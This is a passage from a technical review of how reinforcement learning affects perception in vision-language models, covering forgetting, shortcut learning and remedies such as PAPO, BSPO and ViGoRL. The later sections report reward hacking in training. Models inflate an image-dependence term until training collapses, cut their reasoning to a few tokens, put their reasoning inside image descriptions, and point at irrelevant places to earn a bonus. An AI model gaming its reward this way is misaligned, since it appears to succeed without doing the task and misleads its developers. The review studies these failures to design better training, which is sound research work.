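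The drop from 88.8 to 6.1 may reflect a change in how the model formatted its answers rather than a lost ability to find objects. Jigsaw answers are lists of digits in brackets, and Zhang and colleagues note that tasks with similar output formats suffered most. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone scored 0.0 on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, and 16.3 on POPE, a yes/no test. Random guessing would do better on both, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

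The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain part of the difference. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that the learning rate matters a great deal for text models. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size in a supervised run that taught a model to use software tools, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older tasks. In another experiment, a supervised run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

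*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar result for image classification. Qwen2.5-VL forgot little with GRPO at any setting tested, while forgetting with supervised fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate. The paper also trained Qwen2-VL on a spatial task, then extracted the vision encoders and retrained with them. The encoder from the supervised run still did worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO run did about as well as the original. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably damage the encoder, which makes it a somewhat less likely cause of the losses in the long geometry runs by Ye and colleagues, though those runs used a different model and task.

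### Staying close to the original model

The usual explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is that it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just sampled. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers that someone else wrote, which may be very unlike the model's own.

Suppose a model answers a question with "110" 50% of the time, with "one hundred and ten" 30% of the time, and with a wrong answer the other 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct forms. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct forms, the model uses them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. The new distribution's KL divergence from the old one is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. If supervised examples always spell the number out, a model that imitates them perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.3) = 1.20.

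Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicts forgetting. They measured it as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. For language models, it explained 71%. Changes in the weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well.

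They also checked whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. On chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the source of the answers seems to matter more than the use of wrong ones. In the small experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

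Closeness to the original model can't be the full explanation, though. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models still forgot severely when trained on answers that the original model had generated before training. Those answers should have kept the trained model close to the original. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers made the model overfit to them.

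In experiments with robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy reinforcement learning prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that learning without forgetting doesn't require on-policy training because careful supervised tuning can also achieve it. However, Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of settings for each method and still found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, so poor tuning may not explain the whole difference.

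Even if reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, it may still cause some. Keeping the trained model close to the original can also preserve a tendency to guess, as in the earlier example with a KL penalty.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Writing more before answering can also make models less accurate on perceptual questions. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested this without further training by interrupting three released reasoning models at commas, full stops or line breaks and asking for an immediate answer. Because the weights stayed the same, any change in accuracy had to come from the text the model had written so far.

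Accuracy rose during the early part of the reasoning, then levelled off, and in some cases fell. The fall was clearest on MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks with many detailed photographs and misleading images. Accuracy on them ended more than 2% below its peak. Tian and colleagues call the cause "visual forgetting", meaning that the model gradually stops using the image as its answer gets longer.

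They had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers, and it classified 55% as perception errors and 33% as logic errors. They counted an error as recoverable if Vision-R1 would have answered correctly at any earlier stopping point. The paper gives the recoverable perception errors as 32.35%, but also calls them the majority of perception errors. Both can be true if 32.35% is a share of all errors, since it would then be 59% of the 55.23% classified as perception errors.

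This measure is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of five stopping points would be right at least once 76% of the time. Real answers at neighbouring points are much more alike, so chance would recover fewer errors, but some recoveries may still be luck. The number of answers that were wrong early on and right at the end would be a useful comparison. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence because it includes changes in both directions, but it is only a few percentage points.

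They also found that the share of attention on image tokens fell towards zero as the model wrote. Some of that drop comes from the longer text alone. If a model gave equal attention to every token, 1,000 image tokens would get 91% of it alongside 100 text tokens, but only 48% after 1,000 more words of reasoning (counting one token per word). The model may also have already written down what it needed from the image.

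Showing the image again is a more convincing test. Tian and colleagues inserted it at four points in the reasoning, or inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image". These are average scores on four benchmarks:

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Reminder to look | Image shown again |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

On MMStar, VLAA-Thinker scored 49.7, compared with 54.9 for the original Qwen2.5-VL. Showing the image again raised VLAA-Thinker's score to 52.9, closing more than half of the gap without changing the model's weights. A run that inserted an unrelated image would show whether the image's content helped. The original model might also benefit from seeing the image twice.

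### Longer answers and less attention to the image

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On perceptual tests, the original models did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did worst. The reasoning models also gave less attention to image tokens, especially in the deeper layers. When the researchers made one of these models write longer answers, its attention to the image fell further.

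The effects of training method and answer length are hard to separate. On a set of 500 perceptual questions, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 90 to 140 tokens per answer and scored 60.3% to 63.3%. The two that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning averaged 163 and 188 tokens and scored 55.7% and 59.2%. The longer answers could have caused the lower scores, or supervised fine-tuning could have caused both the longer answers and the lower scores.

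Liu and colleagues varied the length of the same model's answers by limiting the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, or shifting its internal activations in a direction that separates long answers from short ones. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, and it tended to peak at shorter lengths on perceptual tasks than on mathematics.

Shifting the activations could produce such a curve even if length had no effect. The researchers shifted them one way for shorter answers and the opposite way for longer ones, and a large shift in either direction might disrupt the model and lower accuracy. The other two methods don't have this problem, and the paper reports the same general pattern for them.

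Long reasoning can also help perception. Chung and colleagues tested models after supervised fine-tuning on text alone and found that they read geometry diagrams much better than before. The models wrote "Wait" or "But wait" more often on questions they had newly learned to answer than on questions they had always got right. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reconsidered and corrected their first reading. Alternatively, the models may have written these words more often because the newly solved questions were harder, whether or not reconsidering helped.

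### Changed weights or a longer answer

To separate the two effects, researchers can test the model before and after reinforcement learning with both short and long answers. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Model | Short answer | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 57 |
| After training | 58 | 54 |

If the original model normally answers briefly and the trained one reasons at length, an ordinary comparison gives scores of 60 and 54, a loss of 6 points. When both answer briefly, the loss is only 2 points, which must come from the changed weights. The other 4 come from the trained model's longer answer. If we compared the two models on long reasoning instead, we would attribute 3 points to the weights and 3 to the answer length, so it is best to report each model's score with both short and long answers.

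Two answers of the same length can still differ in content, so a stricter test would give both models the same written reasoning and let each finish it. If the original model also fails when given the trained model's reasoning, the text itself is misleading. If only the trained model fails, training has changed how it uses the image or the text.

Tian et al. and Liu et al. varied answer length only in the reasoning models, so their results don't show how much the weights contributed. That contribution probably depends on the model, since in tests by Zhao et al., answering immediately removed ViGoRL-Spatial's loss but not Video-R1's.

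Reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers longer. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reasoning got shorter as accuracy rose. Among the models Liu and colleagues tested, the longest answers came from models that had first been trained to imitate worked solutions. When long answers harm perception, the supervised examples may therefore be a bigger cause than the reward.

### Why the results differ

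The type of image probably explains much of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues asked about lines and angles in geometry diagrams, which resemble the mathematics problems many of these models trained on. Liu and colleagues used many photographs and asked questions such as how many people are present. Tian and colleagues found that long reasoning did more harm on benchmarks with photographs than on mathematics and logic. A model could easily become better at reading marked angles and worse at counting people.

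Tests also differ in how small a mistake they can detect. RefCOCO typically accepts a slightly misplaced box, while the plots that Ye and colleagues used require the exact coordinate. The jigsaw-trained model could therefore have lost some of this precision without its RefCOCO score changing.

Larger models read diagrams better, but it isn't clear that reinforcement learning affects them differently from smaller ones. Chung and colleagues tested VL-Rethinker, which had no supervised stage, at two sizes. Its average score across the ten kinds of fact rose from 63.6 to 67.2 at 7 billion parameters and from 75.4 to 79.3 at 72 billion.

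Long training doesn't always harm perception either. The jigsaw run used the same 3-billion-parameter model in which Ye and colleagues found a loss. It lasted 27,360 steps of four puzzles each, or more than 100,000 puzzles, well past the point where the model in the geometry runs began to lose accuracy. But a model has to use the image to solve a jigsaw, while it can improve at geometry problems even when they come without diagrams. The jigsaw run also included a KL penalty and repeated each training example far less often. Training the same model on geometry with that penalty and many more distinct problems, then testing it on the paired plots, would show whether the task itself explains the difference.

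## Experiments that change the tasks or the reward

Researchers have tried several ways to protect or improve perceptual grounding during reinforcement learning, and each also tests an idea about what weakens it. For example, if a model learns to read images once its training questions no longer allow shortcuts, the shortcuts were probably hindering that learning. But many of these methods change several things at once, which makes the cause harder to identify.

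### Questions that need the image

Ye and colleagues changed the training questions but kept GRPO and its usual reward for correct, properly formatted answers. They wrote 720 small programs that draw plots with 8 or 12 labelled points. Each program draws two versions of its plot, like the K8 pair described at the start, and comes with two questions. One is a discovery question, such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?", and the other is only "Which point is lowest?" Asking both questions about both versions gives 2,880 prompts. In some pairs the plot changes but the answer doesn't, so a model can't succeed just by changing its answer whenever the image changes.

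Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered these prompts correctly 0.3% of the time without the image, so p_G in the two-strategy model is close to zero. For 92.9% of the prompts, the image raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate and its sampled answers with the image included both right and wrong ones, so GRPO could learn from them.

The researchers then tested the model on new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot:

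| Question | Before training | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.425 | 0.740 | 0.875 |
| Find a named point | 0.620 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Read a point marked with an arrow | 0.610 | 0.820 | 0.890 |

The model was trained only on discovery and identifying points, but it improved on all three tasks. Its discovery accuracy fell to zero when the test images were grey.

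Blind training produced almost none of the normal gain here, though it produced nearly four fifths of the gain on geometry problems at this model size. Models trained on real plots scored 0.354 higher at discovery than models trained on grey ones, across four seeds, after 30 steps and with real images at test. A general habit, such as finishing with a clear answer, therefore can't explain the improvement.

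The new skill also carried over to the pairs of plots from the long geometry runs, where the 7-billion-parameter model's pair accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.948. The 3-billion-parameter model had lost between 0.042 and 0.048 on these pairs after 400 steps of geometry training, but it gained 0.130 after 30 steps of training on the constructed plots. A reward for correct answers can therefore improve this ability in a model that lost some of it when trained on other data. The run on constructed plots was much shorter, though, so it doesn't rule out a later decline. On tests with other visual formats, including tables, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores changed by at most 0.053.

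### Adding a shortcut to the same questions

The constructed plots lack text shortcuts, but they also look much more like the test plots than geometry diagrams do. To separate these two explanations, Ye and colleagues kept the plots but added a written description of each one to the prompt, detailed enough that the model could answer the training questions from the text. After 30 training steps, they tested the model on 20-point plots without descriptions. Its discovery accuracy had risen by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for models trained without descriptions (95% interval for the difference 0.163 to 0.243).

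The lack of descriptions at test doesn't explain the whole difference. Even with descriptions at test, the model scored at most 0.655, while the models trained without them reached about 0.75 from the plot alone.

This is strong evidence that a model learns less about reading images when an easy text strategy is available. But the model trained with descriptions still got better at reading plots. The shortcut can explain why perception improves less, but this experiment doesn't show that a shortcut causes perception to decline, as it did in the long geometry runs.

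### Learning after the reward levels off

The average training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but discovery accuracy on new 12- and 20-point plots kept rising until about step 75. Half the reward is for format, so a reward of 0.97 still allows 6% of the answers to be wrong. If every answer had a 6% chance of being wrong, 27% of groups of five would contain both right and wrong answers, so the model could keep learning.

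The 20-point plots are also harder than the training plots, which leaves more room for improvement. The researchers restarted the 100-step run three times, each time resetting the KL penalty's reference to the current model, which let the model move further from its starting point. Much of the gain came after the reward had levelled off.

### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Ye and colleagues also mixed the constructed prompts with ordinary questions from ViRL39K, keeping the total at 7,200 prompts over 30 steps. The untrained model's accuracy on held-out ordinary questions was 0.509.

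| Share of constructed prompts | Change in discovery accuracy (20 points) | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| One third | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| All | +0.330 | 0.419 |

When one third of the training prompts were constructed, the model got 83% of the full gain in discovery. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose by only 0.010, compared with 0.039 after ordinary training. Raising the share of constructed prompts to two thirds did not improve discovery further.

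Training only on constructed plots lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.090, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Part of this loss may come from the answer format, because the constructed prompts require a coordinate or a label, not a choice between options. Each mixture had only one run, so small differences between mixtures may be due to chance.

All of these results come from synthetic plots, where the researchers can make sure the text contains no clues. That is much harder with photographs. The researchers also kept the vision encoder frozen, so the experiments don't show what would happen to an encoder trained on the same questions.

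### Rewarding dependence on the image

Developers can also keep their existing questions and change the training objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add a term to GRPO that grows when a response depends on the image. The method, called PAPO, takes a response the model has written and computes its probability twice, once with the whole image and once with about 60% of the image patches masked. If *r* is the first probability divided by the second, the term is

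r − ln r − 1

The term is zero when masking doesn't change the response's probability. It is 1.61 when masking makes the response a quarter as likely, and 0.64 when it makes the response four times as likely. The term doesn't depend on whether the response is correct or which part of the image matters.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 49.9 across nine test scores when trained with PAPO, compared with 47.9 with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 61.7 with PAPO and 58.8 with GRPO. About 60% of the larger model's gain came from one object-counting test, where it scored 89.8 with PAPO and 73.9 with GRPO. The paper also reports a relative improvement of 17.5% over another algorithm, DAPO, but the DAPO run had collapsed during training.

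These scores measure accuracy. A manual analysis of 200 errors gives more direct evidence about perception. The researchers attributed 67% of the GRPO model's errors to misreading the image, and found 30.5% fewer such errors with PAPO. If they gave PAPO the same 200 questions that the GRPO model got wrong, some of this reduction would be due to chance, because a second GRPO run would probably get some of those questions right too.

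### Removing the evidence for an answer

A response can depend on the image without depending on the right part of it. *Evidence-RL* (2026) tries to fix this with a method called Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement. It uses a box around an object that the question may be about, taken from existing labels for the photograph. The method then works in four steps:

1. Replace the visual tokens inside the box with the average of nearby tokens.
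2. Measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes.
3. Repeat this for three other regions of the same size.
4. Compute a margin *m* between −1 and 1, which is positive if removing the object lowers the answer's probability more than removing the other regions does.

The reward is

R = (correctness) × ½(1 + tanh(m/0.2)) + 0.1m

If correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer earns 0.90 at m = 0.2 and only 0.10 at m = −0.2. GRPO can therefore reinforce one correct answer more than another. But a right answer at m = −0.5 earns −0.04, less than a wrong answer at m = 0. The boxes also don't always contain the evidence. In a check on counting questions, removing the labelled object affected the answer more than removing the other regions in only 63% of cases. The reward can therefore penalize a correct answer that the model reached by looking at the image,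 as can Xu's penalty for answers that stay the same when frames are shuffled.

The most useful comparison trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same data with and without the evidence term:

| Test | Before training | Correctness only | With the evidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (images that defy expectations) | 10.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind (fine visual detail) | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
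| MMMU (university-level questions) | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

The evidence term raised the average by 12.6 points, but more than a third of that comes from MMMU, where the correctness-only model lost 30 points. Such a large loss looks more like a breakdown in how the model answers than a loss of perception. On VLMsAreBlind, the reward for correct answers alone produced almost the entire gain. The untrained model's score on HallusionBench is below chance for a yes/no test, which suggests that the scoring program failed to parse some of its answers.

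All of these tests measure accuracy, including the ones *Evidence-RL* groups under "grounding". FREAK comes closest to a test of grounding because its images contradict common expectations, for example by showing a pair of glasses with only one arm, so a model that relies on its language prior will usually answer incorrectly. Rewarding correctness alone raised the FREAK score by 8.8 points, and adding the evidence term raised it by another 4.4.

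The paper also argues that a reward computed only from text can't distinguish a grounded answer from a shortcut that gives the same answer. This is true of a judge that sees only the question and the response. But when the correct answer depends on the image, as in the K8 pair, an automatic check against that answer still rewards looking at the image more often than it rewards guessing.

### Giving more credit to tokens that depend on the video

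Liang and colleagues developed bifocal self-distillation policy optimisation (BSPO) to counter the shrinking entropy gap they had found in video models. BSPO leaves the reward unchanged but uses two comparisons to adjust how strongly GRPO reinforces each token.

The first measure is how much the model's prediction for a token changes when a random fifth of the video's frames are shuffled. For the second, the model compares its correct and incorrect responses and writes short advice for answering the question, and the method measures how much this advice would change the prediction. In a correct response, a token gets more credit if it depends strongly on the video and already agrees with the advice.

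The resulting weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so a token's advantage of +1.22 would become a value between 0.98 and 1.46. BSPO compares each token only with other tokens in the same response, so the average weight is close to 1 whether or not the response as a whole used the video. A correct guess therefore gets about as much total reinforcement as a correct answer based on watching the video.

BSPO nevertheless scored higher than GRPO on all six video benchmarks, with both sizes of Qwen3-VL:

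| Benchmark | GRPO, 4 billion | BSPO, 4 billion | GRPO, 8 billion | BSPO, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 61.6 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| LVBench | 40.2 | 44.3 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| TempCompass | 70.5 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| MVBench | 61.8 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Video-MMMU | 71.4 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 |
| MMVU | 66.1 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 73.3 |

The average gain over GRPO was 6.1 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one. All six benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models rely more on the video. For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either comparison lowered the average by about 2 points. The advice, which isn't specifically about using the video, therefore contributed about as much to accuracy as the shuffled frames did.

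The evidence on grounding comes from the analyses of entropy and altered videos. During BSPO training, the larger model became more certain with the video, while its certainty without the video stayed about the same. The video therefore reduced the model's uncertainty more as training went on, which uniformly sharper predictions can't explain. The model also became less likely to give the original answer when the video was altered to no longer support it. The comparison with shuffled frames seems to matter more for grounding than for accuracy. Without it, the video-specific part of the sharpening fell almost as low as with GRPO.

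### Pointing at the image or describing it first

Other methods change what the model has to write. Sarch and colleagues trained ViGoRL to attach image coordinates to every step of its reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter model searched through many possible chains of reasoning for 1,500 questions, which produced about 30,000 examples, some with a mistake and its correction. The researchers trained ViGoRL, a smaller model, to imitate these examples, then used GRPO to reward correct answers and validly formatted coordinates.

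The imitation stage addresses the problem, described earlier, that GRPO can't reinforce behaviours the model never produces. On the spatial questions used to count visual behaviours, the 3-billion-parameter model now mentioned an average of 3.5 image regions per question and returned to an earlier step 0.47 times, compared with 1.8 regions and 0 returns after ordinary GRPO.

On the spatial benchmark SAT-2, ViGoRL scored 62.9%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary GRPO. A version trained in the same way but without coordinates scored 58.7%, so the examples and other parts of the training account for about two thirds of the 12.9-point improvement, and the coordinates for the remaining third. ViGoRL did slightly better than ordinary GRPO on BLINK (48.5% versus 46.5%) and slightly worse on RoboSpatial (67.1% versus 69.7%), but both differences are within the margin of error.

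People who checked ViGoRL's coordinates judged 72.8% of them accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% on VStar, and a version that could zoom in on the points it named scored 86.4%. Zooming gives the model more detailed images, though, so the higher score doesn't show that it reads the original image any better.

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) instead required the model to describe the image before reasoning about it, and gave an extra reward if the language model could answer the question from the description alone. This check is looser than Wu and colleagues' reward for exact transcription, but it works for images that cannot be fully transcribed.

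They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on charts for the first two tests below and on everyday scenes for the last two:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with descriptions | Reward for descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| MMBench | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

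Requiring a description accounts for about two thirds of the average gain over GRPO. The full method also needed a KL penalty that weakened during training. With the usual constant penalty, the method scored only 60.9 on MathVista.

Xia and colleagues say that ordinary GRPO leads models to ignore the image, but they support this with example responses and accuracy scores, not with tests that remove or swap images. A written description may also help simply because the model can refer back to it while reasoning.

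### Replaying older tasks

Phan and colleagues found that training on reasoning questions made their 7-billion-parameter model worse at marking objects. Their method, RECAP, mixes the reasoning questions with examples of locating objects and reading text. It also gives more weight to training goals that are improving slowly or fluctuating.

| Training | LISA (marking objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MathVerse |
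|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Replay with equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

Replay with equal weights restored the LISA score, so RECAP's adjusted weights aren't needed to restore it. The adjustment may not have made much difference, because by step 100 the reasoning reward's priority score was about 0.3 higher than the format reward's, which RECAP's formula turns into only about 6% more weight. Some of RECAP's lead over equal weights may therefore be variation between runs.

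The recovery on LISA is more consistent with forgetting than with shortcuts, because the score returned even though the reasoning questions, and any shortcuts they allowed, stayed in the training data. But a model could also learn to use the image when marking objects and keep guessing on reasoning questions, which LISA wouldn't reveal. The arithmetic model in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment similarly matched its method to the problem.

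Replay also trains the model directly on locating objects, so the LISA score could rise even if the model had forgotten nothing. RECAP's final score was higher than the untrained model's, which suggests that the model learned something new. Replaying text-reading examples with equal weights didn't prevent the small loss on OCRBench v2.

A clearer test would be to replay only text-reading tasks and check whether the LISA score recovered. Another would be to use a KL penalty without replay to keep the model close to its starting point. Phan and colleagues tried a KL penalty, but they combined it with replay.

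### What the remedies imply and how models can game them

The experiment with added descriptions is the clearest test of shortcuts because it changes little besides the descriptions. The results of the other remedies are consistent with several causes, and some of these remedies give the model new ways to be rewarded without using the image properly.

Experiments with constructed questions support the idea that models learn to use the image when guessing isn't rewarded. However, a model could still exploit regularities in how the programs draw the plots. Ye and colleagues ruled out some of these regularities for the 20-point plots by checking that simple classifiers couldn't tell the two versions of a plot apart. If training mixes constructed and ordinary questions, a model could also learn to read the plots but keep guessing on the ordinary questions.

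**Dependence on the image.** PAPO's gains suggest that GRPO gives too little credit for using the image. But a model can increase PAPO's extra term without reading the image correctly. When Wang and colleagues doubled the term's weight from 0.02 to 0.04 for the 3-billion-parameter model, training collapsed and the average score fell to 34.4. A weight of 0.02 was enough to cause collapse in the 7-billion-parameter model, which began to write unrelated words in its reasoning. Adding a penalty on uncertain predictions prevented that collapse, but not the one at a weight of 0.04. *Evidence-RL* reports that when Qwen3.5-9B was trained with PAPO, 58% of its responses reached the length limit, and many repeated themselves.

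**Dependence on one region.** Using the evidence term implies that a reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish well enough between ways of reaching them. One version averaged the term over every token of the reasoning. The model learned to raise this average by dropping words that didn't depend on the object, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. When the term covered only the final answer, the reasoning averaged 49.3 tokens.

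BSPO's results suggest that reinforcement learning weakens grounding partly because it reinforces every token equally. BSPO keeps its token weights within a narrow range, which limits how much a model can gain by making its predictions unstable when frames are shuffled. But shuffling leaves the content of each frame intact, so the method may give too little credit for reading something visible in a single frame.

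**Coordinates.** ViGoRL's results suggest that some useful visual behaviors are too rare in the starting model for GRPO to reinforce. But the ViGoRL reward checks only that coordinates are valid, not that they mark the right object. In the version that zooms in, the model could repeat the same point, so Sarch and colleagues added a bonus for points at least 10 pixels apart. A model could get this bonus by pointing at irrelevant places.

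**Descriptions.** The gains with Visionary-R1 fit the idea that models start reasoning before they have extracted enough from the image. With a weak, constant KL penalty, however, the model put its reasoning in the description and left the reasoning section empty. Xia and colleagues used a language model to check the descriptions and told it to reject any that contained reasoning or answers. Even with this check, a poor description can earn the reward if the question can be answered without the image.

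## Comparison with known forms of over-optimisation

Researchers knew of several ways reinforcement learning harms text models before they studied its effect on perception. One is over-optimisation, in which training raises a score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

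### The curve for a learned reward model

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its choices between pairs of responses, then used one of the smaller models to train a language model. During this training, the smaller model's ratings of the language model's responses kept rising, but the gold model's ratings rose and then fell.

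Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The gold score R, measured from the starting model's level, followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β. At the peak the slope is zero, so

log d = α/β − 1

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of β·d.

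With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where log d is 1.5, d is 4.48 and the divergence is 20.1. The score falls back to its starting level when log d reaches 2.5, at a divergence of 148. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to a divergence of 41 and raises it to 2.24.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed nearly the same. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn this may depend on the training settings.

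The formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so those results aren't evidence for the logarithmic form over the quadratic one.

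Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons the scorer learns from. Their theory and experiments suggest that the gain grows with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only 40%. For their smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training it, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

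### Right answers, unchecked methods

The geometry score in the long runs by Ye and colleagues also rose and then fell, but it matches this curve only loosely. Under the formula, the gain at twice the peak distance is 2(1 − log 2), or 61%, of its maximum for any α and β. Gao and colleagues found that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps when they used no KL penalty. If the same were true of the geometry runs, a score that peaked at step 200 would have lost 39% of its gain by step 400, but the geometry score lost only 13–15%.

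A more important difference between the scorers is that a reward model can score a bad answer above a good one, and training then makes such bad answers more common. An exact check of a geometry answer rarely makes this mistake, although it may fail to parse an oddly formatted answer. But it doesn't check how the model reached the answer.

In the two-strategy model, the expected reward J counts every correct answer, while Q = π·p_L is the share of answers that are correct because the model looked. Suppose the model looks half the time, with p_L = 0.60 and p_G = 0.30. Then J is 0.45 and Q is 0.30. If training teaches the model text patterns that raise p_G to 0.70, and the model ends up looking only 20% of the time, J rises to 0.68 while Q falls to 0.12. The answer check is therefore a poor measure of grounding, even though it measures correctness exactly.

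The gap between J and Q exists from the first step, even on familiar questions. A larger or better-trained answer checker would not shrink it, whereas a larger reward model does reduce β.

Overfitting is a closer parallel. Gao and colleagues point out that the score on a limited set of training questions is a proxy for ability on new ones. Training too long on the same geometry problems could therefore lower accuracy on unseen problems, even if the answers are checked exactly. Overfitting would not directly explain why the model also got worse at reading plots.

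### Four effects and their remedies

Four different effects can raise reward while perception gets worse:

- **Over-optimisation of an imperfect scorer.** The scorer misjudges more answers as training moves them away from the ones it learned from.
- **Reward hacking.** The model earns reward for answers its developers would reject, such as a stock phrase that the scoring rule happens to favour. Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case of this.
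- **Forgetting.** The reward may be accurate, but the updates disturb a skill that the training task doesn't use.
- **Shortcut learning.** The rewarded answers are correct, but the model can reach them without the image.

They should respond differently to four changes in training:

| Effect | Better answer check | Replaying older tasks | Stronger tie to the starting model | Tasks that require looking |
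|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Higher, later peak | Little change | Less loss, but also less gain | Little change while the scorer misjudges answers |
| Reward hacking | Removes the loophole | Little change, since the loophole still pays | Slows it, especially if the behaviour starts out rare | Little change if the loophole works without the image |
| Forgetting | No change | Restores the replayed skills | Helps only partly | Helps if they use the lost skill |
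| Shortcut learning | No change, unless it also checks how the model reached the answer | Little change on questions the model can guess | Preserves the starting mix of looking and guessing | Makes guessing unprofitable |

A KL penalty only partly protects against forgetting because it compares the trained model with the starting model on the training questions alone. As Phan and colleagues point out, it therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its other skills. If no training question asks the model to mark an object, the way it marks objects can change without increasing the penalty.

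Tasks that require looking at the image should reduce both forgetting and shortcut learning, so an improvement doesn't show which one caused the problem. The earlier experiments gave some support to each, and both could happen in the same run. The effect of adding written descriptions to the plots suggested shortcut learning, while the recovery of object marking after replay suggested forgetting.

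Researchers disagree about what to call guessing from the text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts it as reward hacking, and Xu calls the share of answers that survive shuffled frames a "visual-hacking score". Ye and colleagues blame the task and write that such a model "has not failed to look; nothing required it to". Both descriptions fit the gap between J and Q. Treating guessing as hacking suggests making the reward depend on how the model reached its answer, as Xu's penalty tries to do, while treating it as a shortcut that the task allows suggests changing the questions.

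### Hacking a reward for image questions

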